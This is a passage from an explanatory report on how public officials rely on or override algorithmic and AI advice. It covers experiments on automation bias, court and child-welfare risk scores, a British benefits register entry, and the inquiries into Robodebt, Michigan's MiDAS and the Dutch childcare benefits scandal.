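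A third of the professionals worked without recommendations. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest used a "generic" system that considered both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the system could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two systems equally often, but not very closely. Even when a system's advice clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Yet the advice changed who was chosen. Professionals working without either system favoured women. With the fair system that preference disappeared, and with the generic system it became a preference for men. The generic system also made them less likely to choose Italians.

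The Commission has summarised the study in two different ways, both accurate. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that the professionals "largely ignored AI advice". EU Policy Lab (2025) emphasised that they were just as likely to follow a system programmed for fairness as one that was not, and warned that human oversight may perpetuate discrimination. A weak influence can matter a great deal if it always pushes in the same direction. Suppose employers choose between one man and one woman 10,000 times, and a system raises the share of men chosen from 50% to 55%. Men gain 500 jobs, although no employer has followed the system blindly.

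Gaudeul and colleagues describe the professionals' behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a system even when it would help. Most participants would have earned more by following either system completely, and overriding the advice still failed to filter out the discrimination. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices about as much with AI as without it.

### Caseworkers with a chatbot that is sometimes wrong

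Language models allow a more direct test, because researchers can give people answers that experts have already marked right or wrong. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for benefits. The caseworkers do not decide claims, but they need much of the same knowledge as the officials who do. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food benefits. For 94 of them, every question came with a suggested answer, supposedly from a chatbot. The researchers varied the share of correct suggestions from 53% to 100%.

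| Accuracy of the chatbot's suggestions | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53% to 73% | 57% |
| 80% to 93% | 73% |
| 96% to 100% | 76% |

On average, even the worst chatbots helped caseworkers. But individual wrong suggestions sharply lowered accuracy, most of all on the questions caseworkers found easiest, where it fell by two-thirds compared with no suggestion. For example, if unaided caseworkers answered 75 out of 100 easy questions correctly, those shown wrong suggestions would answer only about 25 correctly. Many of the misled caseworkers must have been able to find the right answer by themselves.

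That makes the easy questions the best evidence of overreliance in the experiment. The researchers had asked participants not to search the web or consult other tools, so many had no way to check the chatbot's suggestions on hard questions. Unaided caseworkers got only 22% of those questions right, about what guessing would produce. In that position, it is reasonable to follow a chatbot that is usually right, even though it sometimes leads to a wrong answer. On easy questions, the caseworkers could have checked the suggestions against their own knowledge, but they often failed to do so.

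The same caseworkers also rejected good advice. With chatbots that were at least 96% accurate, they answered 76% of questions correctly, so they must have rejected at least a fifth of the correct suggestions. On hard questions, caseworkers with a chatbot that was always right still got 35% wrong. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". It starts when the chatbot is about 80% accurate, which is close to the 85% accuracy of the real chatbot that inspired the study on the same questions. The caseworkers seem to have had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones, and a general warning to trust the chatbot less would also have led them to reject more correct suggestions.

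A medical experiment offers a useful comparison because it recorded each person's judgment before they saw the AI's advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with AI estimates. Wrong AI advice overturned correct judgments at a rate of about 7%, within the 6% to 11% range found in earlier medical research.

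### Why the results seem to conflict

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias in experiments with 2,854 people. Gosciak and colleagues found that wrong suggestions badly misled caseworkers. These findings are compatible because the experiments measured different things.

| Experiment | Did people defer more to AI than to a human adviser? | Did wrong AI advice mislead them? |
|---|---|---|
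| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | No, and civil servants deferred less | Not measured |
| Kahn and colleagues | No significant difference | Yes, in about 8% of cadets' trials with wrong advice and 18% of the public's |
| Selten and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Not measured | Discriminatory advice shifted their choices |
| Gosciak and colleagues | Not measured | Yes, with accuracy down by two-thirds on easy questions |
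| Rosbach and colleagues | Not measured | Yes, at a rate of about 7% |

The right-hand column matters more to someone who loses a benefit because of a wrong output, since that person is no better off if the official would have believed a human colleague just as readily. The comparison with a human adviser matters to an agency choosing between a consultant and a software package, or to a researcher studying whether officials defer more to machines than to people.

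The rates in the right-hand column also vary widely, probably partly because wrong advice was easier to spot in some experiments than in others. The Dutch school board members had the contrary evidence beside the score, in a three-row table, and most used it. In the easier aircraft rounds, participants could check the advice with a quick look at a picture. The caseworkers had only their memory of the rules, and they did worst. The experiments differ too much in tasks, participants and measures to prove this explanation, but Kazim and Tomlinson also link reliance to results that are hard to verify.

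### What short experiments leave out

Participants in a vignette experiment decide a few short, invented cases, with no queue of others waiting. Time pressure can change the results in ways that don't show up in a count of errors. Rosbach and colleagues set a time limit for half of the images they showed to pathologists. Under the limit, wrong advice did not overturn the pathologists' judgment more often, but they relied more heavily on the AI and their errors were larger. Some earlier studies found that time pressure increased reliance on automation, while others found that it reduced it.

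Most participants were also new to the system and used it for only a few minutes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that deference could grow as officials gain experience with systems that usually work. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that early experiences with a system strongly shape how people use it later, so early errors might make officials defer less. Officials may also stop using a tool. Use tended to decline during a 14-week workplace trial of the Los Angeles chatbot, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*.

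None of these experiments gave participants a manager with a target for closing cases. Officials under that pressure might accept outputs they would question in an experiment. Interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment suggest that such pressure matters. Professionals said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a system.

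The experiments also lacked personal liability. The Joint Research Centre's participants could lose only a few euros, and the cadets earned a little course credit just for finishing. A benefits officer who wrongly overrides a fraud flag may have to explain the loss alone, while one who accepted the flag can blame the system, which would encourage officers to accept flags. Fear of a lawsuit or an inquiry might instead encourage them to check, and these experiments cannot show which pressure is stronger.

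Participants also received a recommendation in every case where they could act on one, so the experiments measure errors of commission but not how common errors of omission are.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, notes that experiments give people and machines the same task but are less realistic, while studies of real courts struggle to make a fair comparison. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) came closer than most to combining realism with a fair comparison in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, a randomised trial in which staff who decide unemployment claims in Colorado worked on real past cases. Some of the staff had a language model that drafted follow-up questions for claimants and employers, and they could edit or delete those questions.

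The staff rated the model highly, and the questions they produced with it were much better than those in the historical records. But colleagues working without it in the same trial did equally good work at the same speed, so they also outperformed the historical records, perhaps because they knew researchers were watching or had more time for each case. The researchers did not plant wrong outputs, so the trial did not measure how many the staff would have caught. If taking part in a trial improves officials' work that much, it may also improve their checking, and the same people could miss more errors on a normal working day.

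## Records of how officials use AI advice at work

An office that uses advisory software can calculate how often its officials override the software by comparing its suggestions with their decisions. A low override rate could mean that officials accept the suggestions blindly, or that they review them carefully and the software is usually right. Distinguishing between the two requires an independent check of which suggestions were wrong.

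A high override rate does not prove that officials review AI advice well. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) studied bail judges who could override an algorithm in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than chance.

### Polish job centres

In 2014 Poland's job centres began using a computer to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. The computer calculated a score from 24 pieces of information. Some were facts such as age, gender and disability, and others came from an interview in which the clerk had to match each answer to an option on a fixed list. The list for the main obstacle to finding work had 22 options. According to HIIG, a Berlin research institute, 2% of people fell into the first profile, 65% into the second and 33%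 into the third. The third was for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, and in practice job centres offered them little.

Clerks could reject the computer's choice but did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to early statistics cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Most lacked the time to consider the profile in detail, and they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a change. HIIG adds that the rules made it hard to move a person to another category.

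None of those reasons involves trusting the computer. Clerks accepted about 99% of the system's outputs, but in the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed.

Nobody knows how many of the accepted profiles were wrong. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, because single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be assigned to the third profile. This finding concerns the scoring rules and doesn't include a count of misplaced people. The override rate may also understate how often clerks disagreed with the system. AlgorithmWatch reports that practice varied between offices and that staff sometimes adjusted decisions to suit the unemployed person. A clerk who did this by picking a different answer from the list would have changed the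 profile without recording an override.

Poland's Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have specified which data the system used. The government abolished profiling in June 2019. By then it had become a routine procedure, according to *Profiling help for an unemployed person*.

### A faulty score in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a way to identify wrong outputs, which the Polish statistics lack. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect should be investigated. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20. It estimated how likely each child was to be removed from home or reported again, and displayed the highest score. If any child's score for removal reached 18, the screen labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in",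 and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

The fault made database queries return zeros for some facts about families, so some workers saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the score each family should have received. They excluded families already under investigation and reports that the law required the county to investigate, which left 11,802.

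They then compared families whose workers had seen similar scores. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the families whose score was too low and only about 30% of the others. If workers had relied on the score alone, the two shares would have been the same. Among families who should have had the mandatory label, the share investigated hardly depended on the score displayed, even when that score was more than 12 points too low.

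Workers were worse at discounting scores that were too high. Outside the top range, there was no comparable sign that they corrected such scores. In the top range, they investigated 66% of all families with the mandatory label and 57% of those who had it by mistake, although some of the families labeled by mistake may have needed an investigation for other reasons.

The recalculated score is only a prediction, so agreeing with it doesn't prove that a worker was right. Investigators' findings from their visits are better evidence. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15 who were then investigated, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

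The workers may never have suspected an error. They could hear the caller and look up the family's records, and the correct facts in those records would have led them towards the correct decision whatever the screen showed. The tool did not explain its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed the facts it was using, but might also have stopped opening the original records.

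The workers did not ignore the tool. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the families who would have qualified for the mandatory label. Afterwards they investigated 71%, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%.

The county has since fixed the fault. It has also used a score to allocate housing support, and recorded why staff set the score aside in favour of another assessment. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024) lists the most common reasons, including inconsistent residence in the county and poor data on the client. With white clients, staff often cited little use of services, and with Black clients, the lack of an identification number in the system. An agency can learn more from such a list than from an override rate, because the list shows which people's scores are based on limited data.

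A more recent trial in another American county tested whether a similar score protects children. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, report that teams of about five social workers could consult the score for a randomly chosen set of families, and did so in at least 73% of decisions. Hospital admissions for child injuries were 21% lower among these families than among those for whom the score was unavailable. The teams did not investigate more often when they had the score, either overall or for high-scoring children.

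The score helped teams even though they didn't follow it. Notes from their meetings suggest that they no longer had to search for a family's history and could focus more on the current allegation. The score predicted removal into foster care, whereas the teams also had to judge whether a visit would do any good. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone, although the trial never used the score alone to make decisions.

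### Kentucky judges and the recommendation to release

Kentucky has scored defendants awaiting trial since 1976. In 2011 the score was based on 12 questions about matters such as previous convictions and missed court dates, and judges saw only whether the defendant was rated low, moderate or high risk. A law that took effect in June 2011 added a recommendation that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money bail. About 90% of defendants fell into those two groups.

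According to Stevenson and Doleac (2018), the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendation to release them without money bail. It actually rose by four points, from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the law. The median judge released only 37% of these defendants without money bail, rejecting the recommendation about two-thirds of the time. Some judges followed it in more than 70% of cases, and others almost never did.

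The recommendation changed a great many decisions, although those figures make it look nearly useless. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared low- and moderate-risk cases, which gained a recommendation in June 2011, with high-risk cases, which did not. The method of calculating risk stayed the same. Just before the law, judges released 32% of the low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*). After it, such releases rose by about half.

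Part of that increase could have come from the risk levels, because the law also required judges to consider them. Albright estimates that judges were already using the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20% or so, Albright attributes an increase of 30% to 40% to the recommendation alone in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk. An override rate measures how often officials end up disagreeing with advice, and it can stay high even when the advice changes many of their decisions.

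Albright's explanation is that judges get blamed when someone they release commits a crime, but nobody can see that a jailed defendant would have behaved well. A recommendation to release lets the judge share the blame with the legislature. Stevenson and Doleac also stress political pressure, since Kentucky's circuit judges must win elections. In New Jersey, where the governor appoints judges and two successive governors supported reform, jail populations fell sharply after a bail law that included risk scores. That law also made other changes, so the comparison is only suggestive.

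De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Albright, which found that Kentucky judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the tool more closely. This resembles the selective adherence that experimenters have looked for, although the judges could see case details that the ratings left out.

More than half of the early increase in releases without bail had also disappeared by the beginning of 2016, and Megan Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that judges were "going back to their prior ways". Kentucky has since replaced the 2011 tool with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score used in dozens of American jurisdictions. The Kentucky Court of Justice (2026) describes a procedure in which pretrial staff apply the score together with orders from the state's supreme court, and some defendants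 go free before a judge sees them or has the chance to reject the advice.

### Randomised trials in Dane County and Utah

Researchers who want to know whether judges were right to reject a score face a problem called selective labels. When a judge requires bail, nobody learns how the defendant would have behaved without it. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes this problem as judging a new system with data produced by the old one.

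From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court commissioners in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) and its recommendation in a randomly selected half of first hearings. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses this random assignment to compare errors in decisions made with and without the PSA. The paper defines an error as requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it, or releasing without bail someone who then misbehaved.

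In a hypothetical example of the method, defendants are randomly assigned to two groups of 1,000, and only one group's commissioners see the score. H is the number in each group who would behave well if released without bail, which is about the same in both because assignment is random. Commissioners without the score release 600 people who behave and 100 who do not. They therefore require bail unnecessarily from H − 600 people, and adding the 100 who misbehave gives H − 500 errors. Commissioners with the score release 620 who behave and 110 who do not, which gives H − 510 errors. The score therefore prevents ten errors, and we can calculate this without knowing H.

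The error rate did not change in the real data, which covered 1,891 hearings. Ben-Michael and colleagues also calculated limits on how well the score could have done alone, and found that it would have made significantly more mistakes than the commissioners about missed court dates and violent crime, mainly by recommending bail for people who did not need it. A language model they tested in place of the commissioners also did worse.

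Counting how often decisions match a recommendation can overstate how much officials rely on it. In the same trial, commissioners who saw the recommendation followed it in about three-quarters of cases, but commissioners' decisions also matched it in 70% of the hearings where they could not see it. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from a similar trial with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. The table gives the share of decisions that matched the recommendation.

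| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County | 69.9% | 75.5% | 5.6 points |
| Utah | 42.3% | 48.3% | 6.0 points |

Judges in Utah overrode the tool about twice as often as commissioners in Dane County, yet the tool changed decisions by almost the same amount in both places. It tended to be harsher than the commissioners in Dane County but more lenient than the judges in Utah, who still required cash bail in about 72% of the cases where they saw a recommendation to release. The Utah judges made these decisions from paper files without a hearing, so they had evidence besides the recommendation but no defence lawyer to argue with them.

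The final results from Dane County agree with the interim ones. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) found that decisions shifted modestly towards the recommendations. Among defendants with the second-highest score for new crime, for example, release without bail fell from 58% to 45%. But there was no significant change in arrests for new offences (28% of defendants in the group with the score, 27% in the group without it), missed court dates, time in jail or racial disparities.

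Griffin and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The score may not have distinguished risky defendants well in Dane County, and bail may have had little effect. They estimate that bail would deter only about 5% of defendants from misbehaving. Imai and colleagues similarly object that risk scores predict what a defendant will do if released without bail, but not whether bail would make a difference. A judge may therefore reasonably accept the prediction and reject the recommendation.

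These results fit the wider research on courts, where *Man and machine* finds that AI advice has had modest effects at most. Dane County is now reconsidering its pretrial system, and in February 2026 a national programme selected it for 12 months of expert help with the review, according to WisPolitics' *Dane County* (2026).

### What British departments publish

Since February 2024 the British government has required central departments to describe their algorithmic tools in a public register. Only 47 entries had appeared by early 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Everything, everywhere, all at once*. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) submitted one of the most candid.

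DWP's *Employment and Support Allowance Online Medical Matching* describes a tool for a benefit paid to people whose health limits their work. The tool matches claimants' own descriptions of their condition to an official list. The version introduced in 2020 compared spellings. It matched chronic fatigue to chronic renal failure, and was right 35% of the time. In 2024 DWP replaced it with a language model that compares meanings. The model was right in 87% of 360 test cases, and its monthly accuracy now averages 91.4%.

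The matched condition goes into the benefit system automatically, and an agent then reviews the case. DWP lists the risk that this human review "is not meaningful". It responds by training staff so that they check the result and "do not simply accept" it, and an on-screen task reminds them to check the code for the condition.

That risk has become harder to manage as the tool's error rate has fallen from about two in three to one in twelve, because reviewers tend to check less when errors are rare. DWP argues that better matching has reduced the overall risk of a misclassified claim, which is probably true, but catching the remaining errors depends more on the agents' vigilance.

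The entry gives no override rate, although DWP could calculate one from the agents' corrections. It also doesn't explain how DWP calculates the monthly accuracy figure. If the department counts every match that agents leave unchanged as correct, careless checking would make the tool look more accurate. An independent check of live cases would show how accurate the tool is. DWP planned one, but the register describes it as "still outstanding" because operational staff seem content with the tool's accuracy.

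DWP has disclosed less in other records. An algorithm also selects Universal Credit claims for *targeted case reviews*, and a benefits adviser posted DWP's response to a freedom-of-information request about these reviews under the title *‘There will always be a human intervention’*. DWP disclosed only those words in the relevant part of one assessment and blacked out the same part of another entirely. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that DWP's analysis of a fraud model relied on staff to review high-risk claims but did not mention automation bias. The campaign group Big Brother Watch accuses DWP of withholding information that people need to understand how such tools affect them.

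The National Audit Office's report on HMRC's travel-data checks gave the share of investigated matches that turned out to be right. DWP's entry would be more useful if it included a figure of this kind.

### Working conditions that help officials catch errors

Access to evidence that had not passed through the tool seems to matter most. Allegheny's workers had the telephone call and the family's original records, and they compensated for many scores that were too low. The Los Angeles caseworkers misled by a chatbot had only their memory of the rules. The two groups did different jobs, so the comparison can't isolate the cause, but De-Arteaga and colleagues also consider access to the records a key reason for their result.

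They add that Allegheny's workers had learned to read those records before the tool existed. Staff hired later may never have decided a case without a score, and the study cannot show whether they would do as well. Whether staff judge a case before or after seeing the AI's output may also matter. In laboratory experiments reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, people judged cases more accurately when they decided before seeing a wrong AI assessment. DWP's agents work in the opposite order, since the tool has already registered a condition when they open the case.

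Polish clerks said they failed to question profiles because they lacked time. The child-protection teams in Grimon and Mills's trial also had only minutes per family, but they used their score well. One member looked up records while another took notes, and then the team discussed the case, which was more than a single clerk could have done in the same time.

Officials sometimes override AI advice even when they have to justify doing so. Allegheny's workers needed a supervisor's approval to disregard a mandatory label, yet they declined to investigate about a third of the families who had one. Polish clerks changed almost nothing, partly because they feared what a supervisor might say afterwards. Getting approval in advance may be easier than risking blame later because the supervisor shares responsibility for the decision.

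Fear of blame can lead officials to reject advice as well as accept it. It led Polish clerks to accept the computer's profile and Kentucky judges to reject recommendations to release defendants. Both groups chose the option that was easier to defend, which was not necessarily the more accurate one. Holding officials personally accountable may therefore only make them more careful to avoid the mistakes that others will notice.

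Most of the officials who freely rejected advice were dealing with predictions about what people would do. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly found distrust of algorithms in such tasks, where some errors are unavoidable, and automation bias in tasks where a correct answer already exists, as with a medical diagnosis or a cockpit alarm. Matching a claimant's illness to a list and checking whether a football match took place are tasks of the second kind, so the independence of American judges is weak evidence that officials will catch errors in them.

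## Official inquiries into automated benefit systems

Agency records rarely include an independent count of errors. But after a scandal, a government may have to reopen thousands of old decisions, hand over its emails and answer questions in public. This happened with Robodebt in Australia, Michigan's MiDAS unemployment system, and the Dutch tax authority's checks on childcare benefits. In each case, software helped officials demand money that people often did not owe, and the officials continued despite warnings.

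### Robodebt and income averaging

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services searched for overpaid benefits by comparing the income recipients reported every fortnight with what employers told the tax office they had paid them. The employers' figures covered longer periods, often a whole year, so the department's software divided each figure equally among the fortnights.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have concealed A$13,000 while on benefit. If the benefit were A$500 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200, the software would calculate that she should have received only A$100 a fortnight. It would bill her A$5,200, or A$400 for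 each of the 13 fortnights, and the department could add a 10% penalty of A$520, even though she owes nothing.

A researcher who studied averaging for the later public inquiry explained in Austaxpolicy that the method works particularly badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. A student who claims benefit until December and starts a full-time job in January is in the same position as the woman in the example.

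The department had compared these records for years before Robodebt. Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission (Australia's highest form of public inquiry), describes the earlier process in an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). Each year, the department picked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply more detailed pay records.

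Robodebt's planners wanted to review 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. In September 2016 the department began sending 20,000 notices a week, equal to the number of files it used to review in a year. It could do this only by removing officers from the process and making recipients disprove the employer's figure. Some had to account for earnings from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. To push people online, staff left the compliance division's phone number out of the letters.

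If a recipient did not reply, the software averaged the income and raised a debt. Only about 40% of people had made contact in the 2015 pilots, so the department could have predicted what would happen. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online system had debts based on averaging. Replying could carry the same risk, because some people logged on and confirmed the correct annual total without being warned that the software would then average it. The royal commission considered "removing the human element" a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

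The scheme was also unlawful. Australia's Social Security Act bases entitlement on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so an average could not by itself prove a debt. Averaging gave even less support for the penalty, which required proof that the person had failed to report a change in income. Holmes describes several warnings about averaging that reached the Department of Human Services or the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for policy.

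| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services' own lawyers doubted that averaging fitted the law | Officials left averaging out of the proposal to cabinet |
| During the scheme | Tribunal members ruled that averages alone could not prove a debt | Human Services corrected those cases and went on averaging |
| 2017 | The Ombudsman asked about legality | Social Services supplied new, favourable advice and a false explanation of the old advice |
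| August 2018 | Outside solicitors drafted advice that averaging was not permissible | Officials never had the draft finalised or acted on it |
| March 2019 | Government solicitors found no legal basis for one woman's debt | Human Services recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end her court case |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averages needed further evidence | The government settled the next court case and stopped relying on averages alone in November |

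The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, which made them easier to ignore. A person who won there had the debt set aside, but thousands of others with the same kind of debt never learned of the ruling.

In 2020 the government announced it would refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. It settled a class action on the day the trial was due to start, and paid out about A$112 million in 2022. The claimants' lawyers appealed against that settlement in 2024, after the royal commission uncovered evidence that officials tried to mislead earlier investigations.

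On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in robodebt compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 claimants will share the money. The average is about A$3,800 each. The judge, Jonathan Beach, criticised officials as "insulated and detached" from the consequences of their actions. The lawyers expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, but claimants who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

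The political consequences were slow too. The coalition that introduced Robodebt stayed in government until 2022, when Labor won the election after promising a royal commission. Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its findings in March 2026. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* names two former officials who engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell intentionally misled Social Services officers who were preparing the 2015 cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission did not refer either for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

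The commission cleared Scott Morrison, who had approved work on the scheme as social services minister and later became prime minister. It found that he failed to notice misleading advice because of shortcomings in the departments, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*.

### MiDAS and automatic findings of fraud

Michigan made much the same mistake two years before Robodebt. In October 2013, its Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the US$47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) reports that the agency also laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all of its fraud investigators.

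MiDAS spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter, so a person who worked for the first six weeks and truthfully reported no income afterwards appeared to be lying. Australia's software would have billed that person for a debt. MiDAS could also classify the case as fraud, even though fraud requires an intention to deceive and earnings records contain no evidence of intention.

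MiDAS posted a multiple-choice questionnaire to people's online accounts and gave them ten days to reply. It was checking claims up to six years old, so many of the accounts were dormant, and the agency sent no email or letter telling people to check them. If someone didn't reply or picked an incriminating answer, MiDAS recorded fraud, stopped their benefits and imposed penalties. These details come largely from the claimants' allegations, which a federal appeals court had to accept as true at an early stage of their lawsuit. However, the state later acknowledged that no human had checked the computer's conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*.

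The agency stopped issuing automatic findings in August 2015 and then began rechecking the old ones. The results depended heavily on which cases it checked.

| Cases rechecked | Number | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First review, late 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Full review, 2017: computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Full review, 2017: computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Most accounts, including Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), repeat the 93% figure, but the first review covered fewer than half of the 53,633 flagged cases. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports the full review, which covered 62,784 unappealed cases. Its percentages imply that the agency reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70%.

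In most reversals, the agency decided that the claimant had received too much but had not meant to cheat. MiDAS was therefore much worse at identifying fraud than at identifying overpayments, and the "93% wrong" figure does not measure how often it miscalculated benefits.

The last row of the table is the closest any of the three cases comes to measuring human review. Investigators had handled 22,589 of the cases, and the agency still reversed 44% of those fraud findings, which means investigators missed about 9,900 errors. The error rate was 85% without investigators, but they may not account for the difference, because the two groups may have contained different kinds of case. The table also omits everyone whom an investigator cleared at the time, so nobody can calculate from it what share of the computer's mistakes the investigators caught.

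In December 2014 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed US$19,910. He protested in time, but the agency still took his tax refund the following June. In September 2015 it declared its findings void, and it later returned the money. The Michigan constitution forbids the state to take property without due process, which includes fair warning and a chance to respond. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three that people could claim damages from the state for violating that right. Two dissenting justices thought only the legislature should create such claims, while the third would have kept an older test and denied damages in this case.

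Michigan then agreed to pay US$20 million, and a court gave final approval in January 2024. About 3,000 people share the money, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). They are a small fraction of the people whose findings were reversed, partly because an earlier ruling required claimants to sue within six months of losing their property. Many who missed the deadline would still have received refunds, since the agency had separately begun to return US$20.8 million after its review.

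Suing the individuals responsible was harder. In a separate federal case, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, Sutton (2023) ruled for two agency supervisors because the remaining claimants had received some procedural protection before losing any benefits and had not shown that those procedures violated clearly established law. Two software contractors settled for a total of US$180,000. Gilman also reports a US$55 million settlement, still awaiting approval in April 2025, with people who had to repay money before their appeals ended.

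The political damage was milder than in Australia. Sander Levin, a member of Congress, pressed for the full review, and the governor appointed new leaders at the agency. In 2017 the legislature required a human to take part in fraud findings.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud between 2005 and 2019. Short accounts of the scandal often blame the discriminatory algorithm the authority used, but according to Gilman, the authority adopted the automated system only in 2013, so the algorithm could not have caused the earlier accusations. It also does not account for the size of the debts.

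The debts were large because the recovery rule was all-or-nothing. The state paid up to about 90% of a low-income family's childcare costs, and the parents had to pay the rest. If they paid too little or made a mistake, such as leaving out a signature, the authority could demand the whole benefit back. For example, a family with costs of €12,000 might receive €10,800 and have to contribute €1,200, but be able to prove payments of only €1,000. Under a proportionate rule, the authority would count costs of €11,800, set the benefit at 90% of that, and recover €180. Under the all-or-nothing rule, it would recover €10,800, 60 times as much.

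The risk-classification model helped determine which parents officials investigated. It associated fraud with low incomes and with ethnic minorities, and the authority processed data on whether applicants held a second nationality. Because the recovery rule was harsh, being selected for a check could ruin a family. Under a proportionate rule, the selection would still have been discriminatory, but the families affected would have faced extra questions and smaller bills.

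Officials also discriminated without the model. In 2014 a team of fraud investigators classified 317 clients of one childminding agency in Eindhoven as fraudsters, and almost all of them had dual nationality. The case began with tips to the local government. A judge had already found no fraud, and visits to 16 childminders had produced no evidence. The authority had no figures to support the team's assumption that 80% of the people it investigated were guilty, and officials who start from that assumption will treat almost any flag as proof.

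Several checks might have stopped this. Parents could object, but they could not find out what was missing from their files, and they had to prove their innocence. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld demands for full repayment for years. An in-house lawyer at the tax authority reported unlawful conduct in 2017, and the National Ombudsman recommended compensation for the Eindhoven parents in the same year. The authority changed little until journalists took up the story in 2018. In October 2019 the Council of State reversed its position and held that officials could consider whether a demand was proportionate.

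That reversal makes it harder to blame the software, because the authority had for years followed a reading of the law that the country's highest administrative court endorsed. A parliamentary inquiry later concluded that the treatment of parents had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and it criticised the officials' basic mistrust of the people they served.

The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, two months before a general election. The government has promised victims up to €30,000 each, but Gilman (2026) reports that the payments have been delayed. Compensation will not undo all of the damage, since the authorities took more than 1,600 children from affected families into foster care.

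### Deference, savings and refusal to listen

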